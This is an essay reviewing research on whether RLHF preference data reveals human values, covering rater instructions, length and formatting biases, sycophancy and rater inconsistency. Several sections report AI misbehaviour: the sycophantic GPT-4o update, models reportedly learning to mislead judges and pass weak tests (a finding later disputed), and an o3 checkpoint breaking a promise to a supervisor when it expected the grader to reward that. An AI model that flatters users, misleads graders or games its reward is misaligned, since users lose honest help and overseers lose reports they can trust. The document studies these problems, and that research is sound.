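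During training, the researchers also put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, they switched the order and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that this was what they really cared about. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note. The same rater should prefer a reply that writes the note under the first order and one that declines under the second, even if their own view of fake doctor's notes hasn't changed.

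### Changing the question on purpose

Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data. The most informative experiment would have similar people compare the same replies, with only the instructions varying.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran experiments with a simple driving game. They taught every participant the same scoring system, in which reaching a destination earns points, so that the researchers knew what each person was supposed to care about. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

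The three questions can have different answers. For example, a driver might collect a few points while heading away from the destination, or none while heading straight for it. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices towards the path that scored more points within the clip. The effect was statistically significant but small, and there were only nine people in each group. Asking about decision-making produced no significant shift. Training had a larger effect. After people learned to calculate one of the two standards and practised using it, their choices moved clearly towards that standard.

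The effects weren't always intended. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one kind of judgement significantly increased another.

Because the scoring system stayed the same, these shifts must have come from how people turned what they cared about into an answer. Raters' choices can therefore change while the underlying goal doesn't. The experiments were small and used a game, so they can't show how large such effects would be for chatbots.

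Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find this hopeful. Any algorithm that infers goals from choices relies on an assumption about how people choose, and instructions can bring people closer to that assumption. In the main wording experiment, the reworded questions more often produced rewards that led to near-perfect play. The researchers also suggest asking more than one question. Someone can think that winning a lottery is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a mistake, and having both judgements gives an algorithm more information than having either alone.

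So instructions can make it easier to recover what someone cares about, as long as they only tell the person how to express it. But many labelling instructions for chatbots also tell raters what to care about. Examples include "Reward humility" and the guidance to mark down flattery in the leaked documents Cox described. Raters may also override their own judgement without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes did this to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

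One comparison that does involve chatbots found that changing the rater's instructions had little effect, but the rater was an AI model. *AIR* (2025) tested several ways of asking for judgements, with and without written guidelines, and trained a model on each set of results. The trained models averaged between 40.7 and 42.7 across five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before training. Adding guidelines to a plain comparison of two replies lowered the average from 41.7 to 41.2. These benchmarks mostly measure general ability, though, so two models could score the same even if one was much more frank about people's business plans.

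### What the instructions leave open

Raters have to interpret even the most detailed guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A developer might want the chatbot to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to avoid making patients anxious. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, while one who cares most about keeping the user calm may prefer a reply that suggests relaxing and getting some sleep. All three principles are reasonable, and the developer hasn't said which takes priority.

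Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He argued that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, while principles have weight and a judge must balance them. But unlike judges, who give reasons and whom higher courts can correct, a rater usually just clicks on a reply, and a company may then reproduce the result across millions of conversations.

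*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measured this freedom in two public collections of preference data about helpfulness and safety. Raters had a great deal of it and often used it arbitrarily, meaning they chose against the principles for no evident reason. Reward models trained on their choices could closely reproduce the raters' priorities among principles, but chatbots trained with those reward models did not reliably do so. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all differed considerably from those of the human raters.

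*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a ranking of principles can emerge without anyone writing it down. If raters repeatedly favour helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness takes priority in practice.

These gaps in the guidance are the most promising part of the data for learning about raters' values, because raters have to fill them with something of their own. But raters may instead guess what the company wants, or their choices may just reflect tiredness. Coyne points out that when OpenAI told raters to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", it didn't make clear whether they should apply company policy, their own understanding or the standards of their community. If raters interpreted the instruction differently, the reward model learned from a mixture of answers to different questions.

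Anthropic deliberately left more to crowdworkers' own judgment in its early experiments. As Coyne recounts, its researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and they didn't filter workers by agreement. Coyne counts this as a case of using raters as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with workers in a shared channel, which would have introduced some of the researchers' own views into the feedback.

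Companies have since put much more in writing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec serve part of the purpose that labelling instructions served for contractors. Buyl and colleagues describe an earlier version of Anthropic's method, in which a model drew one principle at a time to judge which of two replies was better. This left open how to settle conflicts between principles. In the current constitution, the preference for a frank reply about the café is an explicit instruction.

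Coyne argues that training on written principles still combines the developer's choice of principles with what the model learned in pretraining about how words such as "harmful" apply. If the company publishes the principles, outsiders can at least see what it asked for. They can also discount a ranking that follows the model's constitution, since it is weak evidence about what anyone outside the company thinks.

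### Are the instructions human values too?

A defender of the 2019 claim could reply that instructions express human values too. People write the instructions, and most of what they ask for is what other people would also want, such as a summary that doesn't make things up.

This is a fair point, and it supports a version of premise 4. Preference data does carry information about the drafters' values, many of which other people share. But reading the instructions is an easier way to learn those general values. The raters add many decisions about particular cases, such as whether a summary leaves out something important. Those decisions are useful for training and show how people understand a word like "important", but they reveal less about how much the raters would care about such omissions if nobody had asked them to.

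The reply would be stronger if people outside the company wrote the instructions. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles. Coyne suggests that if this group is representative, a model applying its principles extends the group's judgement instead of the developer's.

Another reply is that the results were similar with different raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, and agreed with each other 77% of the time. The researchers also divided their original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

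That is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely picked up the quirks of a few individuals, but much weaker evidence that the instructions made no difference. The new raters came from the same labour suppliers and did the same kind of paid work, presumably with the same guidance. The five groups had all been through OpenAI's screening and training.

GPT-3 was also easy to beat. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced several more requests for stories, none of them about a frog. InstructGPT wrote the story. People with very different values would prefer InstructGPT's reply. A more revealing test would ask people who have never worked as raters, and who have no guide to follow, to choose between two competent replies that reflect different priorities, such as the frank and the flattering replies about the café.

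## Do raters reward good answers or answers that look good?

Raters also respond to things that no instruction mentions. A rater with a few minutes per comparison can see at once which reply is longer or more confident, but checking which is correct takes work. The raters who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 probably took a similar shortcut. When many raters take the same shortcut, the reward model learns it, and training then favours replies that exploit it.

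### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from feedback training came from longer answers. One of their three experiments used about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. In that experiment, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so the trained model scored hardly better than the original on answers of similar length. The 2% figure is rough because few answers from the two models overlapped in length, but the figure was still only 15% in a run that kept answers shorter.

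Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model. The judges may favour long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the original model's longest answer out of eight won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still.

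The raters only slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of their choices. Yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons and made its confident predictions where length predicted the raters' choice. Someone who used the reward model to study the raters would therefore overestimate how much they cared about length.

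More recent reward models can have the opposite bias, toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 paper, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. One from AllenAI scored 81% in that case and 56% when the correct answer was wordy. Of the five AI judges tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most preferred longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Because the preference reverses between models, it is hard to treat it as evidence of what people value.

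### Confidence and formatting

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the replies. They told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then carefully checked a sample themselves.

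| Tone of the replies | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the replies became more confident, they contained more errors and the crowdworkers noticed fewer of them. Cautious replies had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, so their counts aren't fully independent, but a gap of 22 points is too large to dismiss easily.

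In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of people to score replies for overall quality and another to mark errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have missed some of the factual errors, whereas refusals are easy to notice, so we can't conclude from this that people mind being refused more than being misinformed.

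*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured answers with formatting such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant bias. Training can exploit such a bias quickly, because adding bold text is much easier than improving the content.

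### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy differs from the other biases because people may enjoy it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. The researchers used GPT-4 to label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred.

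No single feature of an answer changed the probability that raters preferred it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that helped most, and truthfulness also helped.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the reply that agreed were probably convinced by the argument rather than flattered.

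But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the claim, and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the reply that agreed less.

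| Source of the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the popular explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters like flattery. The exception is that Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured replies that took the user's side on invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

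Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three projects put people in different roles, in which case the data would partly reflect those roles. An Arena voter picks whatever they like, while a Community Alignment rater may think more explicitly about values.

Chatbots themselves can be far more agreeable than these figures suggest. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which users' simple statements of opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

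### How training enlarges a small majority

Part of the difference may come from the arithmetic of training. Suppose that, before feedback training, a model flatters the café owner 10% of the time and is otherwise frank. Suppose also that 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply, and that the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 0.05. We can then find the best solution to the penalised problem in four steps.

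1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% majority corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ in favour of flattery.
2. Dividing the gap by the penalty strength gives $0.20/0.05 = 4$.
3. The original odds of flattery were $0.10/0.90 = 0.111$. Training multiplies them by $e^4$, which is about 54.6, so the new odds are 6.07.
4. Odds of 6.07 correspond to a probability of $6.07/(1 + 6.07) = 0.86$.

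The model now flatters the owner 86% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would have done so 12% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the *frank* reply, a strength of 0.05 would have reduced flattery to about 0.2%. At that strength, if one rater in ten changes sides, the model goes from almost never flattering the owner to usually doing so.

The reward model in this example represents the raters' 55–45 split exactly. Real reward models add their own errors, such as the excess weight on length that Singhal and colleagues found. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training increases the reward so far that replies get worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the conditions under which a bias in preference data makes replies worse in this way.

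Actual training gives more mixed results than the formula suggests. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 replies to each message and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Two kinds of sycophancy became less common as the number of replies grew. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start, so earlier training must have contributed. A reward model weighs many features at once, so the weight it gives to accuracy can outweigh a slight preference for agreement.

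### Can training teach a model to mislead its raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that feedback training also made models' replies better at fooling people. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the output was correct. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

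Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In one of the question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

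These results are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. For example, the code cut off about 35% of the programming prompts, so the model didn't always see the whole problem. A model that can't work out the right answer can learn little except how to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the one experiment they tried to replicate, they found no evidence that the model had learned to mislead.

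Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Experiments by Hosking and colleagues show why the incentive exists, since a rater who can't detect an error rewards the reply that hides it. It is much less certain how often ordinary training produces a model that misleads people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of feedback going wrong in a released chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

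OpenAI had made several changes at once, to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought this would be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

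OpenAI's tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well, but none of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

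The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with users' choices between replies and how much they used the model. If users reward agreement when they train a model, they will probably reward it again when they test it.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

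The people pressing the buttons were the chatbot's users, with their own plans and worries at stake, so replacing paid raters with users doesn't remove the gap between liking a reply and being well served by it. But we can't tell from this episode how much the buttons contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report testing each change separately after the release.

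### Learning what the grader wants

These biases all concern what the reward favours, but what a model learns from being rewarded is also uncertain. It might come to care about honesty, or it might learn to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Either way, it would behave the same as long as the grader rewarded honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to change its beliefs about what different parties wanted.

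One set of documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. A second set reversed the two preferences. The styles differed in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better in itself. If a model's code matched the grader's described preference in both cases, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'. The researchers also paired the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with invented EU laws.

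On average across 14 coding tests, copies of the model from later in training sided with the grader more than earlier copies did, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

The researchers then tested a moral choice. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The latest copy kept its promise mainly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that cared about completing tasks and leaders who cared about honesty, but 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. For the earliest copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

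This weakens the claim that training transmits values. We can't tell from approved replies alone whether a chatbot has adopted its raters' standards or learned to predict their approval. The difference matters when raters make mistakes or nobody is checking.

The consequences for OpenAI's 2019 claim about *extracting* values are less clear. A model that predicts well what raters will reward has learned a lot about them, even if it uses that knowledge only to get a high score. But raters also reward things like a confident tone and bold text, so a researcher would still need to separate their values from the shortcuts they take when judging answers.

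Højmark and colleagues studied a program that grades code, not a reward model trained on human choices, and mostly used short programming tasks from a single training run. Their method assumes that the invented documents changed only the intended beliefs. They suggest that a chatbot trained on human feedback might think about graders mostly in conversation, but they didn't test this.

### Can developers correct known biases?

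A defender of preference data can reply that these biases are now well known and that developers can measure and remove them. This works to some extent. Sharma and colleagues improved the Claude 2 reward model just by adding a user request for truthful answers before each conversation. Replies selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original.

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter replies won equally often. The results varied a lot between their three datasets:

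- For technical questions, with users' upvotes as the preferences, this almost eliminated the link between reward and length. The trained model wrote shorter answers, and AI judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time.
- For the open-ended questions judged by people, the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
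- For conversations with artificially generated preferences, the link with length hardly changed, and judges preferred the new model only 44% of the time.

The newer correction in *One Bias After Another* had similarly mixed results. It raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy correct answers from 56% to 76% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. Two other models also improved significantly. But DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy correct answers dropped from 84% to 47%, which suggests that its scores had depended on length and on little else that separates right answers from wrong ones.

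*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model shifts training towards exploiting others. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to both long and confident replies, and a developer removes the bonus for length. The chatbot can still raise its score by sounding more certain. The paper lists several biases that remain in the best current reward models, including overconfidence, agreement with the user and sensitivity to the order of the replies.

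Replacing the human rater with an AI judge changes where the bias comes from but may not remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for desirable-sounding values that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies, and chose 20, including empathy and supportiveness. They then trained a small model using judging criteria that emphasised these values. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played them down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

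Each correction also depends on a prior view of what people should have preferred. A developer who balances the data for length has already decided that length shouldn't count, but sometimes it should. *Judging the Judges* included pairs in which one reply was longer because the other was incomplete, and all five AI judges usually, and rightly, preferred the complete reply. An ideal correction would discount padding and keep useful detail, but someone has to decide which details are useful.

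For factual questions, that decision can rest on evidence from outside the data, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. There is much less outside evidence for questions about values. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built puts claims based on faith or moral outlook in a separate category, because no factual check can show whether the user is right. OpenAI could call its GPT-4o update a mistake, even though users in the trial had liked it, partly because the company had already written a standard, its Model Spec, that discouraged sycophancy.

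If 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply about the café, a researcher who sees this as a bias will adjust the data to favour frankness. Another might think that people starting something risky value encouragement, and leave the data alone. The raters' choices can't settle this, because the researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Asking raters what they would stand by on reflection, as Irving and Askell proposed, would help in easier cases, such as when they chose a reply for its bold text, which few people would defend. But many might defend choosing a reply because it was kind.

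## Do raters have settled preferences to report?

Asking raters to reflect on a choice assumes they had a preference when they made it, and sometimes they may not have. A rater who has never wondered how a chatbot should answer "hello" still has to click on something. That click carries no information about values, however good the instructions, but it enters the preference data alongside choices the rater cared about.

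### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers ran into this problem decades before chatbots existed. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, people's answers changed so much that they seemed almost random. He later called such views non-attitudes, and the term now covers any answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

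Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, drew a different conclusion from the same interviews. They rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem in 1971, using pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a bigger one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a settled ranking would have favoured the same bet both times. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. A question about price, for instance, may draw attention to the size of the prize.

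People's rankings and scores of chatbots can conflict in a similar way. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots side by side, then rank them and score them out of 100. The chatbot a person ranked first matched the one they scored highest only 68.8% of the time.

A constructed preference can still draw on a settled value. Suppose the café rater cares about both honesty and kindness. On Monday, after reading several harsh replies, they pick the flattering reply over the frank one, and on Friday they pick the frank one. Their values may be the same on both days, but each choice shows only which value came to mind more strongly.

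Raters may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. The first would probably pick the frank café reply and the second the flattering one, even if they agreed on how much honesty matters. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because each rater would give the same answer again. Researchers would have to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or compare how different groups use it.

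### One greeting, three scores

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in two public datasets. One was PRISM, in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies on a slider (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The other came from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were, without seeing any replies.

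The researchers looked for cases in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. To find them, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and calculated how similar the lists in each pair were. A similarity of 1 means the lists match. They required at least 0.9 for PRISM, but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within each rater's scores.

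| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

One PRISM rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, each time as an answer to "Hello". A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

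Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. That left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, which they classified by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 |
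| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, with scores of 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, with scores of 63 and 85 |

### Checking the numbers

The percentages in the second table apply only to cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings, or even of its inconsistent ratings, are non-attitudes.

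The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain its scores. Their finding that all 18 inconsistent cases with generic content were non-attitudes therefore partly follows from the method. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. This is weak evidence that raters lack settled preferences about values, which are the preferences that matter most for the 2019 claim.

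Some of the repeats may also have appeared on the same screen. After the opening exchange, PRISM raters scored two replies from the same chatbot side by side, and a chatbot can produce the same reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, a rater thanked the chatbot for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies about investing. That seems unlikely to have happened in two separate conversations. A rater who saw two identical replies may have thought the task required them to prefer one. The greeting has three scores, so it must have come up in at least two exchanges.

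The 19.9% for PRISM is ambiguous because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and identical replies. In most of the others, the replies differed at least slightly, so raters may have had a reason to score them differently.

The 19.9% is the share of inconsistent pairs across all raters, whereas the 56.4% is the median of each rater's own share. The two can differ, but an earlier draft reported that only 26.6% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent.

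The paper doesn't explain why the pools differ so much. The larger one probably includes pairs of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four opening replies in each, which could supply about 48,000 such pairs. If so, many of these "inconsistencies" only show that a rater liked one reply more than another.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that four of those pairs differed in meaning. In one pair, the first prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16. For these four pairs, the researchers say in the appendix that a rater is consistent if they scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. About 106 observations meet that standard, but the researchers counted them as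 inconsistent when calculating the 35.7%.

The best evidence comes from the three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those observations. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for the reactor requests. Other researchers might disagree that some of the pairs are equivalent, but differences this large suggest that wording affected many raters.

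A rater's scores may shift a lot without changing which replies they prefer. Someone in a bad mood might score every reply 20 points lower and still rank them in the same order. Standard reward models learn from comparisons, so a shift like that wouldn't affect what they learn.

### When inconsistent raters leave

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Such reversals would matter a great deal to a developer deciding what a chatbot should refuse.

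However, they measured inconsistency differently here, by comparing the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of the same rater's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater could sensibly give 5 to a question about choosing a password and 95 to a request for help with stalking, and would then have a wide spread of scores on privacy.

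The researchers then simulated verdicts from groups of five raters. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew the groups only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. Dropping raters at random would presumably also reverse some close verdicts, so we can't attribute every change to inconsistency.

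The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. This leniency would be a bias only if the stricter scores were closer to the truth, and consistency can't show that they were, because a rater who scored every prompt at 100 would also be consistent.

### Asking the same people again

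Studies designed around repeated questions avoid the problem of matching texts. In two experiments reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the information. On cases that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, they did so at most 1% of the time in the larger experiment, which had 82 participants.

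Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed similar choices by 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

These people weren't answering at random, or they would have departed from their usual answers about a third of the time or more. But two answers from the same person would conflict more often than the percentages suggest. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a $2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 = 24\%$ chance of giving different answers on two occasions.

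The kidney studies were about patients, not chatbots, but they tested moral judgements much more directly than the greetings in PRISM did. They suggest that people have settled views on easy cases and less settled views on hard cases, where their values conflict. Developers most need the hard cases if they want to learn how people weigh one value against another.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of those comparisons, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. People did not object to 91% of the 200 reversals. One person had chosen a reply that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person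 praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment is evidence that a written justification, which some developers collect alongside choices, may not give the real reason for a choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants saw the swapped reply by itself, and they may have forgotten the wording or trusted the page. Some of their explanations also matched the reply they had really chosen.

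### Noise, averaging and attention

A defender of preference data could say that all this is noise, which statisticians know how to handle. For example, developers could estimate each rater's reliability and give unreliable raters less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that models for doing this exist but argue that different problems need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but should ask again more carefully if the answer depended on wording.

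Another defence is that errors cancel out across many judgements, but that depends on the kind of error. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and pick at random, while 80% of the rest favour the frank café reply. Raters then choose the frank reply $0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 68\%$ of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the random choices shrink the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75, but the frank reply still has the higher reward.

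Now suppose those four in ten form a preference in response to the question, and its wording leads all of them to choose flattery. The frank reply then wins $0.6 \times 80\% = 48\%$ of the time, so flattery comes out slightly ahead. Hiring more raters would only make the developer more confident in that result.

Errors also do more damage in close comparisons than in clear ones. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's early preference data after deliberately reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest to a tie almost destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real uncertainty should do less harm than this, because a rater who picks at random reverses only about half of the close choices. Still, the kidney studies suggest that unstable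 answers are most common in close comparisons.

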